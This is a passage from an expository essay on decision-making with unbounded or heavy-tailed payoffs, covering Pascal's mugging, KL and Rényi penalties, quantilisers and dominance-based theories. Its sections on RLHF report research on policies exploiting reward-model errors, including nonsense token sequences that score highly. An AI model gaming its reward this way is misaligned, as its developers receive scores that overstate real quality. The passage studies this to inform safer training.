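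A starting policy that rarely pays muggers doesn't help much either. Suppose π0 pays once in a million times. A policy that always pays has a KL divergence from π0 of ln(10^6), or 13.8, so with β = 1 the penalty is 13.8 and the gain is nearly 100,000. The agent would be as likely to refuse as to pay only if π0 gave paying a probability of about e^(−99,995), and the mugger could overcome even that by doubling his promise.

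If one action is to play the St Petersburg game, Z is infinite. Every policy that plays with positive probability has infinite expected utility and can have a finite penalty, so the formula gives no way to choose between them. The problem is worse for an agent with a universal prior and a computably unbounded utility, because by de Blanc's theorems its actions generally have no finite expected utility to put into the formula.

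### When the score is only a proxy

Developers of language models use the same penalty for a different reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training the language model will produce responses that score highly because of those mistakes. Developers therefore penalise KL divergence from the original model, π0, hoping to keep the language model's responses within the range that the reward model scores accurately.

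*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this hope can fail when rewards have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. It proves that if the scores under π0 have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has a mean score above M and a KL divergence below ε.

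The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Choose a high score t and a constant c smaller than t.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, multiplying each of their probabilities by the same factor. Scale down the other responses evenly.
3. The mean score rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t now falls on scores above t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the original chance of a score above t. In a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

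Suppose the original chance of a score above 10^6 is 10^-12. Raising it to 10^-4 adds at least about 10^-4 × 10^6 = 100 to the mean. The divergence is about 10^-4 × ln(10^8) − 10^-4, or 0.0017 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, higher thresholds give even better bargains:

| Score threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | Rise in mean score, at least about | KL divergence in nats |
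|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-12 | 10^-4 | 100 | 0.0017 |
| 10^9 | 10^-18 | 10^-7 | 100 | 0.0000024 |
| 10^12 | 10^-24 | 10^-6 | 1,000,000 | 0.00004 |

The policy in the first row behaves like the original model at least 99.99% of the time. If true quality has a light tail, a divergence this small barely changes average quality, so the extra 100 points come from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the policy gets an enormous score but its responses are no better on average than before training, catastrophic Goodhart.

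When scores have light tails, a large gain in the mean requires a large divergence. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a divergence of d nats can raise the mean by at most √(2d). The 0.0017 nats that raised the mean by 100 points in the earlier example can raise it by at most 0.06 here, and raising it by 100 takes 5,000 nats.

#### When training on the score still works

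Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for light tails. If true quality has no upper limit and is independent of the error, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. For example, if quality V is normal with standard deviation 1 and error X is normal with standard deviation 2, reweighting by e^(βU) raises the mean of V by β and the mean of X by 4β. Quality keeps improving as β grows, although it accounts for only a fifth of the improvement in the score.

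The result needs thinner tails than their definition of "light" requires. An exponential distribution counts as light-tailed, but if the error is exponential with mean 1, Z is infinite whenever β is 1 or more. A policy can then raise its penalised score without limit by increasing the error alone.

It also matters whether the reward model's errors are independent of true quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The reward model makes no errors on responses whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the rest are normal with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the middle group, so the average quality of high-scoring responses approaches 1 instead of continuing to rise. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why true quality fell after too much training in earlier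 experiments, even though the reward models they tested themselves seemed to have light tails.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal and strong if it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines which occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. In one case, large gaps tend to come with low values of the goal, so optimising the measure drives the goal to zero. The goal falls faster when the gap has a lighter tail, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

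### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The small model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then had the chat model Llama 7B write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for these looked roughly normal. The second test is more relevant because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

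Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored about 2.2, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e^(−1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and raise the mean score by less than 0.03. To exploit a heavy tail, a policy would need sequences that score much higher or that Llama is much more likely to produce.

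These tests cover only two reward models and one search method, and there are more than 10^2,000 possible sequences. A light tail in the total score suggests, but does not prove, a light tail in the error. Any model with a limited input length has a highest score, so no reward model has a heavy tail in the strict mathematical sense, but a score can still behave as if heavy-tailed over the range that training reaches.

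In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack a reward model by searching directly for token sequences, whether or not they made sense. Nonsense could earn unusually high scores. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a markedly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the target reward model's score kept rising, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Reward models whose scores look light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce extreme scores once a policy is trained to find them.

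### Penalties that grow with the likelihood ratio

The KL penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π0(a). The chi-squared divergence grows much faster. Raising an action's probability from 10^-12 to 10^-4 gives a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of (10^-4)²/10^-12, or 10,000.

If scores have a finite standard deviation, a policy with chi-squared divergence D can raise the mean by at most that standard deviation times √D. For example, if the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, the standard deviation is about 0.87. Limiting the chi-squared divergence to 0.01 then keeps the rise below 0.09, whereas limiting the KL divergence to 0.01 nats allows an arbitrarily large rise. But the 1/x² tail in the table has an infinite standard deviation, so a chi-squared limit does not bound the rise in that case.

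Zhang and colleagues study a wider family, the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α raises the likelihood ratio to a power, so it responds more strongly to rare actions that have become much more probable. KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the mean reward to a finite value, if the tail of the reward distribution falls at least as fast as e^(−x^k) for some positive k. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but power laws do not. At order 2, the best policy under such a limit gives zero probability to responses that score below some threshold and reweights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. Under a KL limit, the best policy reweights responses exponentially in their score.

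The guarantee covers a fixed limit on divergence, but not a divergence penalty subtracted from the reward. Suppose the chance of a score above x is e^(−√x), and a policy copies π0 except that it only gives responses scoring above a million. Its Rényi divergence from π0 is 1,000 at every order. If each unit of divergence subtracts one unit of reward, the policy still gets at least 999,000 after the penalty, and a higher threshold would increase this further. Subtracting the chi-squared divergence instead does work, because that divergence would be about e^1,000.

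Their main experiment did use a subtracted penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model, and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, those scores rose and levelled off. Part of this stability may come from a stronger penalty, because every run had the same β and a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence.

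*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already proposed a chi-squared penalty for training language models on human preferences. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there, and proves that optimising a flawed reward with this penalty can improve the true reward. In its experiments, the chi-squared penalty often led to higher true reward than a KL penalty, and its strength needed less careful tuning.

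Other work replaces the KL penalty or improves the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a penalty on steep gradients usually did better than a KL penalty, although periodically resetting π0 to the current policy did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to responses it cannot judge well, and the policy then needed no KL penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support for keeping the penalty in some settings, arguing that an imperfect reward that would lead a very capable agent to catastrophe can still be useful if a KL penalty restrains the agent enough.

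### Bounded rewards

If rewards are bounded, an entropy-regularised policy also limits how much more likely any action can become. If the reward U lies between −1 and 1, then e^(βU) lies between e^(−β) and e^β, so no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(2β). That factor is about 7.4 when β is 1, about 100 when β is 2.3 and nearly 500 million when β is 10.

*DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It has no KL penalty, because such models have to move far from where they started. Its bounded rewards prevent a single strange response from earning an enormous score, but without the penalty nothing limits how far a policy can shift towards answers that the checker wrongly accepts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that bounded rewards always limit how much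 a score can overstate performance, but that this limit is useful only if it is low enough.

Bounding the reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns have heavy tails, so if designers cut off the agent's rewards at some level, the agent has no incentive to account for how far a gain or loss goes beyond that level.

### Quantilisers

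A quantiliser directly limits changes in the probabilities of actions, whatever the rewards. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this design by Jessica Taylor. Designers choose a base distribution over actions, for instance by estimating how likely a person would be to take each one. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10% when q is 0.1, keeping the relative probabilities from the base distribution.

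No action's probability can then exceed π0(a)/q. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, adding up over the actions gives

E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) × E_π0[c]

so a 0.01-quantiliser has at most 100 times the expected cost of the base distribution. The guarantee does not require designers to know what the cost is. A policy can only guarantee this for every possible cost if it keeps each probability at or below π0(a)/q, since otherwise the whole cost might fall on the one action that breaks the limit. Among policies that respect the limit, the quantiliser has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as they can have.

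Suppose a factory's human operators make a mistake once in every million decisions, and each mistake loses 10 million units, for an expected loss of 10 units per decision. A 0.01-quantiliser that copies them makes the mistake at most once in 10,000 decisions, for an expected loss of at most 1,000 units per decision. If an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 has a faulty reward function that scores the mistake 30 units higher than every other action, the odds of the mistake rise by a factor of e^30, about 10 trillion, and the agent makes it almost every time.

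Quantilisers also respond differently to a mugger. Suppose people pay once in a million times, and that this is the starting policy in every row:

| Rule | Probability of paying in the standard offer | If the prize is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Chi-squared penalty of 1 unit of utility per unit | 5% | 1 |
| KL penalty, β = 1, utility between −1 and 1 | at most 7.4 in a million | at most 7.4 in a million |
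| 0.01-quantiliser | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Over 200 such demands, the quantiliser would lose an average of 0.1 units. This protection comes from people's reluctance to pay, not from any judgement about tiny probabilities. If 1% of people paid, a 0.01-quantiliser would pay every time. A quantiliser also has to rank its actions, which it cannot do if their expected utilities are undefined.

Heavy tails do less damage to a quantiliser's score. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x², the top 1% of responses score above 10 and average 20, compared with an average of 2 for all responses. But the quantiliser's choices may not be much better than the base distribution's. Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues covers an agent that, like a quantiliser, picks at random from actions scoring above some threshold. If the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier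 tail, average quality returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. A smaller q would then add risk for almost no benefit.

#### Where the guarantee fails

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated decisions. A 0.1-quantiliser can make each choice up to 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so if a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, making each choice separately could make the disaster 10^10 times as likely. Quantilising over complete plans would limit the factor to 10, but the agent would have to compare all the plans in advance.

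The guarantee is also of little use if ordinary actions have large hidden effects in both directions. For example, if each ordinary action eventually does either 10^15 units of good or 10^15 units of harm, with equal probability, the average effect is zero. But the expected harm alone is 5 × 10^14 units, and a limit of 100 times that gives no protection. A quantiliser might keep the harms while losing the benefits that offset them. *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects are unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guaranteed limit on losses. If losses are bounded and only the benefits are not, maximising and imitating can both have better guarantees than quantilising.

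*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examines quantilisers in worlds where some states display a false reward. Choosing at random among high-reward states helps if most of those states are genuine, so the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how common they are.

### What language models bid

We cannot tell from training penalties of this kind how a finished model handles an unlikely prize, but experimenters can ask the model. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offered the St Petersburg game to 28 language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek released up to April 2026. They described the game with a first prize of 2 dollars, asked for the most the model would pay to play, and required a single number as the answer. They ran each prompt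 10 times with the models' randomness set to zero and 30 times at a moderate setting, and took each model's median bid. For most models, they turned extended reasoning off.

At the moderate setting, 26 of the 28 models gave finite bids, with a median of 10 dollars. At zero, 25 gave finite bids, with a median of 20 dollars. These bids are low compared with the infinite expected value, but several times higher than the medians of 1.50 and 1.75 dollars that Hayden and Platt found among people. Asking the models to calculate the expected value first made little difference, and 23 still gave finite bids.

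Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the game that stops after 20 tosses and pays 2^20 dollars if heads has not come up. Its expected payoff is 21 dollars, and most models bid 21. Many therefore bid more for the shortened game than for the full one, even though the full game never pays less and sometimes pays more. A consistent discount on unlikely prizes therefore cannot explain their low bids for the full game.

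Other versions of the prompt stated how much money the model had. With 10,000 dollars and 100 games to play at a fixed price, about half the models bid 100 dollars a game, the most they could afford, although 100 games usually return less than 2,000 dollars in total. With either 100 or 10,000 dollars and a single game, 13 of the 28 would stake essentially everything or named no limit. Someone who pays 10,000 dollars for one game makes a profit about once in 8,192 attempts.

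Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" changed the pattern only slightly. With randomness set to zero, the experimenters classed 27 of 112 results across the four kinds of variation as human-like, up from 13. They based that label on earlier research and did not give people the same prompts. No real money was at stake. The game is famous, so a model may have learned a conventional answer to the original version that does not carry over to the variations.

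This literature seems to include no tests of offers like the mugger's. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also tests how models choose between gambles, but its examples use even chances, such as a choice between 10 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of 20.

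## Comparing prospects that have no finite expectation

An agent can choose between two options without assigning a number to each. Several methods rank prospects such as the St Petersburg game without giving each one a finite expectation, while leaving value unbounded and keeping ordinary probabilities. Some compare two options directly, and one uses infinite numbers.

### The Pasadena and Altadena games

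Nover and Hájek paired their Pasadena game with another, the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more however the coin falls:

| Toss on which heads first comes | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Altadena payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 11/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 |

In the order of the tosses, the Pasadena expectation comes to ln 2, or about 0.69. Taking one positive term and then two negative ones gives half of that:

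1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Every term on the right is half of a term in the original series. We can also reach any other total by reordering the terms. To get 100, we add positive terms until the sum passes 100, subtract 1/2, add positive terms until it passes 100 again, subtract 1/4, and so on. This works because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. A machine could pick the payoffs with the same probabilities without tossing a coin, and then there would be no tosses to suggest a natural order for the terms.

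The Altadena expectation is undefined for the same reason, so expected-utility theory cannot rank the two games, although anyone who wants more money should prefer Altadena. A satisfactory method must at least rank Altadena higher. It should also do so when the two games use separate coins, because this doesn't change the probability of each payoff. Ideally, it would also put a price on each game.

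### Relative expectation

The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed in 2008 that an agent should average the differences between two options instead of comparing their averages. If options A and B pay a₁ and b₁ in a state with probability p₁, a₂ and b₂ in a state with probability p₂, and so on, the relative expectation of A over B is

p₁(a₁ − b₁) + p₂(a₂ − b₂) + p₃(a₃ − b₃) + …

The agent prefers A to B if the probability-weighted sum of the differences between their payoffs is positive. When both options have finite expectations, this sum equals the difference between those expectations. Altadena pays one dollar more than Pasadena in every state, so the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and Altadena is better by one dollar.

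Relative expectation can also rank two options when neither is better in every state. Suppose an amended St Petersburg game pays 3 dollars more than the original if the first toss lands heads and 1 dollar less otherwise. Its relative expectation over the original is 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1, so the agent prefers it. Stochastic dominance cannot rank these games, because the amended one has a better chance of paying at least 4 dollars but a worse chance of paying at least 8.

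But the method cannot be used to choose between playing the Pasadena game and doing nothing, because the differences are then the Pasadena payoffs themselves, and their sum again depends on the order. It also fails for two St Petersburg games played with separate coins. Sometimes one pays more and sometimes the other does, and the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, so the method cannot even be used to show that the games are equally good.

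We can repair this second gap by replacing one game with a copy that has the same chances but uses the other game's coin. Every such copy gives the same result, provided that the payoff differences between it and the other game have a finite average size. We can show this by capping all gains and losses at some amount N. The capped games have finite expectations that depend only on the chances of each payoff, so every capped copy has the same expected advantage over the other capped game. Capping never enlarges a payoff difference, so this advantage approaches the relative expectation as N grows. With this addition, Altadena on one coin is better by one dollar than Pasadena on another.

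Another 2008 proposal, Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation, does give the Pasadena game a price, ln 2 dollars (about 69 cents). If someone plays many times, her average winnings per game will probably be close to that amount, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of games grows. If she paid 70 cents a game, she would therefore probably lose money over a long enough run. However, the average never converges, because rare, enormous payoffs keep moving it, and the argument hardly applies to someone who will play only once. The St Petersburg game has no weak expectation.

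None of this affects the standard offer of a 10^-10 chance of 10^15 units for a price of 5. Its relative expectation over refusing is still 99,995.

### Hyperreal expectations

A single infinite value, ∞, is too coarse for comparing gambles. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that if salvation has a utility of ∞, then a coin toss for salvation and a one-in-a-million chance of it both have an expected utility of ∞ too. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) replaces this single ∞ with the hyperreals, a number system that contains many infinite numbers of different sizes, as well as infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any nonzero real number.

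Each hyperreal can be written as an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 7, 7, 7, … represents 7, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. We add and multiply hyperreals entry by entry, so 2, 4, 6, … is 2ω. One hyperreal is larger than another if its entries are larger at a "large" set of positions. Every set that omits only finitely many positions counts as large. Whether a set such as the even positions counts as large depends on the choice of a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, of which there are many.

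To value the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on in order and keeps a running total of payoff times probability. The payoffs 2, 4, 8 and so on each add 1, and all others add nothing, so the running totals are

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The nth entry is log₂ n, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. A 50% chance of playing the game halves every entry, so it is worth exactly half as much.

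The value depends on how we arrange the sum. If we add a term for each toss instead of for each payoff, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, … and the game is worth ω. At position 1,048,576, this sequence has reached 1,048,576, while Ord's has reached only 20. Counting payoffs between −ω and ω gives the Pasadena game a value infinitesimally close to ln 2 and the Altadena game about one dollar more. Counting payoffs between −ω and ω² would instead raise the Pasadena value to about 1.04. Ord acknowledges that he has no principled reason for choosing ω.

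#### The cost of exact infinite values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition fails because no real probability of getting an outcome worth ω is exactly as good as the St Petersburg game, which is worth only about log₂ ω. Any positive real probability is better, and a probability of zero is worse. Ord would either drop the condition or allow infinitesimal probabilities, one of which would make the two equally good.

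Hyperreal values still let tiny probabilities determine an agent's choices. When an expectation is finite, the hyperreal value differs from it by at most an infinitesimal, so the agent accepts the standard offer. The agent would also give up any finite good for any positive real probability of ω, however small. Ord calls his theory fanatical and doubts that the remedy lies in how we value infinite options. His best guess is that morality sometimes permits choosing an option that is not the best.

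The method also has trouble with a St Petersburg game that pays one dollar more in every state, with prizes of 3, 5, 9 and so on. When payoffs up to 9 are counted, the improved game has a running total of 3.875 and the original has 3. But when only payoffs up to 8 are counted, the improved game has 2.75, because its 9-dollar prize is not yet included, while the original still has 3. The original is ahead at every power of 2 from 4 upwards. If the ultrafilter counts the powers of 2 as a large set, the method ranks the original game higher, even though it pays less in every state.

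Ord suggests a different sum that avoids this. We arrange the outcomes from worst to best and add up payoffs over probability from 0 to 1, stopping 1/ω short of 1. The extra dollar then adds 1 − 1/ω, and doubling every prize exactly doubles the value. However, a half chance of playing the game is now worth half a unit less than half the value of the game. With only a half chance of playing, stopping 1/ω short of 1 removes twice as much of the game's upper tail. This lowers the game's value by one unit, and so lowers the value of the half chance by half a unit. Ord hopes to find a version that is exact for both payoffs and probabilities.

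The value of some gambles has no definite sign. Suppose a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss k, and the player wins k × 2^k dollars if k is odd and loses that amount if k is even. The contributions to the expectation are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, so the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The game is infinitely good under some ultrafilters and infinitely bad under others. Ord accepts only comparisons that hold under every ultrafilter, so he leaves the game unranked against doing nothing. For endless streams of utility, he shows that his approach gives the same comparisons as the older overtaking criterion, which prefers one stream to another if its running total is higher from some time onwards. Someone who only wants a ranking can use that simpler rule, but the hyperreals also provide values that can be used in further calculations.

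Russell and Isaacs also object that anyone who paid an infinite price would be certain to end up worse off. Ord could reply that no guaranteed outcome has an infinite value as small as log₂ ω. But he wants to give such values to endless futures in which good moments become steadily rarer, so he gives up the principle that a prospect cannot be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. This is one of several principles that unbounded utility already threatens.

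### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a theory that does not use expectations. It permits an agent to choose any option that no other available option stochastically dominates. Given a choice between a certain 100 dollars, the Pasadena game and the Altadena game, she may take the money or play Altadena, but she may not play Pasadena, because Altadena stochastically dominates it. This holds whether the two games use the same coin flips or separate ones.

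Lauwers and Vallentyne objected to dominance reasoning with two linked St Petersburg games, each of which pays its minimum of 2 dollars exactly when the other does not. The average of their payoffs is 3, 5, 9 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This is a dollar more than either game pays at each of those probabilities, so the average dominates both games, and it seems odd that an average could be better than both things averaged. Tarsney replies that this is acceptable when expectations are infinite. The example also limits any method that assigns numbers to games. If the method gives the same number to games with the same chances of each payoff, and a higher number when a dollar is added to every payoff, then it cannot always value the average of two games at the average of their values.

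By itself, dominance rules out few choices. For example, it allows an agent to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney's main argument is that it rules out many more choices for an agent who cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is.

#### How the background creates dominance

In one example, an agent chooses between doing nothing and taking a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. The total value of the world is the value resulting from the agent's choice plus a background amount that is independent of that choice.

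1. Pick any total x. The gamble lifts the world from below x to at least x if it succeeds and the background is less than 2 below x. The probability of this is half the chance that the background lies between x − 2 and x.
2. The gamble drags the world from at least x to below x if it fails and the background is less than 1 above x. The probability of this is half the chance that the background lies between x and x + 1.
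3. The gamble dominates doing nothing if the chance of a lift exceeds the chance of a drag for every x.
4. The range for a lift is twice as wide. The condition therefore holds if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3 lives.

A sufficiently spread-out background meets this condition if its tails are not too thin. If β is the density, Tarsney requires |β′(x)|/β(x), the proportional rate at which it changes, to have a finite upper limit. The Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side, just qualifies. Its density is

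β(x) = (1/2ρ) e^(−|x|/ρ)

where ρ measures its width, and the rate is 1/ρ everywhere except at the peak. In the gamble above, any ρ greater than about 2.1 lives is enough. A normal distribution fails, because its density changes ever faster, in proportion, further from the centre.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Tarsney proves a general theorem about when one option dominates another. Compared with the alternative, an option may raise the chances of reaching some levels of value and lower the chances of reaching others. It is dominant if the total increase across all levels, divided by the total decrease, exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range of the options' payoffs. Stretching the background brings that factor closer to 1, so any option with a higher expectation eventually becomes dominant.

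His numerical example uses a Laplace background with a 95% chance of lying between −500 and 500 lives, which makes ρ about 167. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two people. Its expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p exceeds about 0.25226. If success instead saves 2,000 people, the expected value is positive when p exceeds 0.00025, but the gamble dominates doing nothing only when p exceeds about 0.0030, twelve times as high.

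#### A link with the exponential rule

For a Laplace background centred on zero, we can work out exactly when a gamble dominates a sure amount t. The chance that the background falls below a negative level x is ½e^(x/ρ). Adding t multiplies this chance by e^(−t/ρ), and adding a gamble with payoff v multiplies it by the average of e^(−v/ρ), as long as x is low enough. The gamble therefore does at least as well at low levels if

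−ρ ln E[e^(−v/ρ)] ≥ t.

If this holds, the gamble also does at least as well at every higher level. The left side is the exponential certainty equivalent with θ = 1/ρ, which is a cautious valuation. An agent who respects dominance must therefore accept a gamble if this cautious valuation exceeds the price, whatever her own attitude to risk. She must refuse only if the corresponding bold valuation, with θ = −1/ρ, is below the price. If the price lies between the two valuations, she may accept or refuse.

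The St Petersburg game is worth at least about 7 units to her if ρ is 100, and at least about 30 if ρ is a billion. The bold rule gives the game an infinite value, so it is permissible for her to pay any price for it.

A chance p of any prize, however large, has a cautious value of at most about pρ. In the standard offer, that is 10^-10 × ρ, so she must pay 5 units only if ρ is greater than 5 × 10^10. The same limit applies to the standard threat. If ρ is below that limit, a mugger cannot oblige her to pay by naming a larger number. It also makes no difference whether she faces 200 independent demands one by one or as a single policy, because the exponential certainty equivalent adds across independent gambles.

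#### Why distant uncertainty might matter

On this theory, what an agent must do here depends on her uncertainty about places she cannot affect, contrary to the idea behind Separability. Tarsney defends this with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, who can choose either 100 more years of happy life or a 10% chance of 1,500 more years. Either choice seems permissible.

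Suppose a box will also give Methuselah a random number of further years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative, drawn from a Laplace distribution with ρ = 10,000. Choosing the 100 years no longer guarantees him 100 happy years in total. His chance of getting at least that many is 50% if he takes them and about 50.2% if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total. Tarsney thinks he should now clearly gamble, and that someone who counts the welfare of the whole universe is in the same position.

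The gamble is dominant only when ρ, the width of the box's distribution, exceeds about 1,600 years. If ρ were 1,000 years instead of 10,000, neither option would be dominant.

*Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* describes such gambles as "in some sense guaranteed to be better" than the safe option. This is misleading because Methuselah's gamble still fails nine times in ten. It only improves his chance of reaching any given total, sometimes by very little.

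#### How wide the background is

Suppose a safe option saves s lives and a long shot has an enormous payoff. Tarsney estimates that the agent must take the long shot only if its probability is at least about s divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of its middle half). He puts that range at at least about 10^9 lives, and perhaps much more. At 10^9, the threshold for giving up 5 lives is about 5 × 10^-9, so the agent may refuse the standard offer. With a Laplace background, she must accept it once the range exceeds about 7 × 10^10.

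By Tarsney's own figures, the range could easily be larger than that. He estimates that more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived on Earth and says that we know very little about whether their lives were good or bad on average. If the average value of those lives could be a billionth of a human life, positive or negative, the uncertainty from this source alone is around 10^12 human lives. An agent who counts animals would then have to pay the mugger. Tarsney accepts results of this kind, saying that if dominance requires a gamble that looks fanatical, we have discovered a strong argument for taking it. His position is consistent, but it makes protection against muggers depend on estimates of animal welfare that nobody can make with much confidence.

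#### What shape the background has

If the tails are heavy enough, their exact weight makes a modest difference. Tarsney repeated his numerical case with a Cauchy distribution that had the same 95% interval but much heavier tails. The threshold for saving two people rose from 0.25226 to 0.25969, and the threshold for saving 2,000 rose from 0.0030 to 0.0095.

Thin tails matter more because they can prevent dominance. If the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the gamble that saves two or kills one fails to dominate doing nothing, but only because of totals more than about 480 standard deviations below the mean, which have a probability of less than 10^-50,000. Tarsney gives several reasons for expecting heavier tails. One is that a mixture of distributions has tails as heavy as those of its heaviest-tailed component, so an agent needs only some credence in a heavy-tailed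 hypothesis. In this example, a credence of 10^-1,000 in a Laplace background with ρ = 1,000 would make the gamble dominant. The argument is mathematically sound, but it allows a tiny probability to determine what the agent is required to do, and the theory was meant to reduce that kind of dependence.

Tarsney also offers a physical reason. A prior that some cosmologists use for the curvature of a finite universe implies that the probability density of its volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3). The probability that the universe is larger than a given volume then falls only a hundredfold when that volume is increased a thousandfold. If the average welfare of its inhabitants might be positive or negative, the distribution of total value has very heavy tails on both sides. The expected total is then undefined whatever the agent does, so she can't even choose between saving 4 people and saving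 5 by comparing expected totals. Under both dominance and relative expectation, saving 5 is better.

A paperclip agent's background distribution differs in having no lower tail, because the number of paperclips in the universe cannot fall below zero. Suppose the agent can make 5 paperclips for certain or take a gamble that might make none. If it thinks there might be fewer than 5 elsewhere, only the safe option guarantees a total of at least 5. So no gamble that might make fewer than 5 can dominate the safe option, however good the odds. The theory therefore permits this agent to refuse the mugger, but also to refuse a 99% chance of a trillion paperclips.

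#### Replies and related results

The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz found the same effect independently. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that if one option has a strictly higher mean than another, adding suitable independent noise to both makes the first stochastically dominate the second. The noise must generally carry substantial tail risk.

*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) adds that a heavy lower tail is not enough to decide between two gambles. Suppose an agent can save one person for certain or take a 10% chance of saving five. The certain rescue has twice the expected value. But if the upper tail of the background is as thin as a normal distribution's, then for high enough totals the background is more than ten times as likely to fall no more than five lives short of the total as no more than one short. The gamble then gives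 a better chance of reaching those totals, so the certain rescue is not dominant.

Tarsney's theorems also require the background to be independent of the options, which may not hold in practice. Someone deciding whether to fund a project for insects may be unsure whether insects are conscious. That uncertainty affects both how much value the world already contains and how much the project would add, so she cannot treat the two as independent.

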